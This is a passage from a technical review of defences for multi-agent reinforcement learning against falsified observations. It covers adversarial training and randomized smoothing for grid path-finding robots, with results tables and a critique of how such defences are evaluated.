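A learned adversary can target harm directly, but agents trained against it may learn to resist only the attacks it tends to use. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2025) addresses this with a two-part adversary. One part picks actions that would lower the team's reward and gets a bonus for varying them. The other searches for false observations that would induce the agents to take those actions. Training against this adversary exposes the agents to a wider range of attacks. In tests on StarCraft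 and simulated driving, Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that the teams withstood several kinds of false observation and still performed well when their observations were accurate.

### Adversarial training and smoothing for path finding

The newest results come from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, published in May 2026. Four robots on an 8 × 8 grid share one policy and have 64 steps to reach their goals. Each robot sees the 5 × 5 patch around it as 75 numbers, each 0 or 1, that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal.

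The first method, Adv-PPO, starts from a policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. It makes four changes to the training:

1. It falsifies about 30% of the observations in each batch of training data, by up to 0.15 per number. It calculates the false observations against a frozen copy of the original policy. In early trials that attacked the current policy instead, the robots soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.
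2. It penalises the largest change in action probabilities that it can find within the same limit.
3. It adds a cheaper penalty for changes caused by small random errors of up to 0.08.
4. It keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack on separate validation episodes, rather than the one with the highest ordinary reward.

The penalty in step 2 is zero for the first 5% of training and then grows gradually, so that the robots learn the task before they learn to resist attacks.

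The second method, Adv-PPO+MACER, trains the result for another 50,000 steps. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.10$ to an observation several times and counts how often the policy still prefers its original action. If $p_A$ is that share and $p_B$ the share of the next most common action, the safety margin is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

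where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Training penalises any margin below 0.20. To reach that target, the original action has to win about 97.7% of the time if there is only one competitor. (The printed formula uses counts, which don't change smoothly with the policy and so give no gradient to train on. A working version would average the action probabilities.)

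The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals. The last two columns are for the ten-step search, restarted five times:

| Training | No attack | Mean of 21 attacks | Worst of 21 attacks | Search, $\epsilon = 0.20$ | Search, $\epsilon = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

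Neither method reduces performance much when nobody attacks. Each percentage for a single policy comes from 30 episodes with four robots, so the difference between 95.8% and 96.7% is one robot out of 120.

The improvement under attack is large but depends heavily on the attack. In the worst of the 21 settings, the success rate rose by 75 percentage points, from 2.5% to 77.5%. Against the ten-step search at $\epsilon = 0.20$, it rose by only 10 points. The mean success rate of 94.8% overstates the defence's strength because 11 of the 21 settings are random disturbances such as sensor noise. At $\epsilon = 0.30$, the restarted search reduced the success rate to 75.8%, slightly below the reported worst case.

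In this environment, rounding the observations would be a much simpler defence and would work better. Every true observation consists of zeros and ones, so rounding each number to the nearer of the two removes any error smaller than 0.5. At $\epsilon = 0.20$ or 0.30, the original PPO policy would then act exactly as if there were no attack and keep its 95.8%. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* rules out any processing between the sensor and the policy so that the comparison is only about training. The results still show that training can make a network less sensitive to such errors. Rounding would not help against an attacker who can turn a 0 into a 1, or with sensors that measure continuous distances.

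### How a defence can look better than it is

A team that trains against a permanent swap in the two-state game earns 100 under the swap and 0 without it, so a test that used only the training adversary would miss the weakness. RMA3C and RMAAC were both tested against the adversaries they had trained with. A fairer test would freeze each finished policy, including the baselines, and train a new adversary against it from several random starts. The path-finding methods have a milder version of the problem, because the validation attacks used to select the policy were of the same two types as the targeted attacks in the final test, though the maps were different. All of those attacks try to change the robots' next action, so the results don't show how the robots would cope with an adversary that plans over a whole episode.

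A weak attack can also make a defence look unnecessary, as the ten-step search at $\epsilon = 0.20$ would for ordinary PPO. The score without an attack matters just as much. In the two-state game, a team that tosses coins keeps 100% of its unattacked reward under any perception attack, but that reward is only half of what is available.

A policy can have a large certified safety margin and still perform poorly. In the path-finding experiments, one policy learned to imitate an Adv-PPO policy while increasing its own safety margin. It had the largest certified margin, 0.207 compared with 0.141 for Adv-PPO+MACER, but even without an attack, only 57.5% of its robots reached their goals. Its mistakes led it into situations that the original policy had never demonstrated, so it had not learned what to do there.

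Even the margin of 0.141 guarantees very little against the attacks in the experiment. It limits the overall length of the error, so with 75 numbers it covers every attack only up to an $\epsilon$ of $0.141/\sqrt{75} \approx 0.016$, less than a tenth of 0.20. The margin also applies to a version of the policy that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each observation, and only about 65% of robots using that version reach their goals when nobody attacks.

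*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* concluded, on limited evidence, that a defence may work against one kind of disturbance and fail against another. The study also found that ordinary training settings affect robustness. Stopping training early and letting the critic learn faster consistently helped, while sharing one network among all the agents, as the path-finding robots do, could hurt. A new defence should therefore be compared with an equally well-tuned baseline, or it may be credited with gains that came from tuning.
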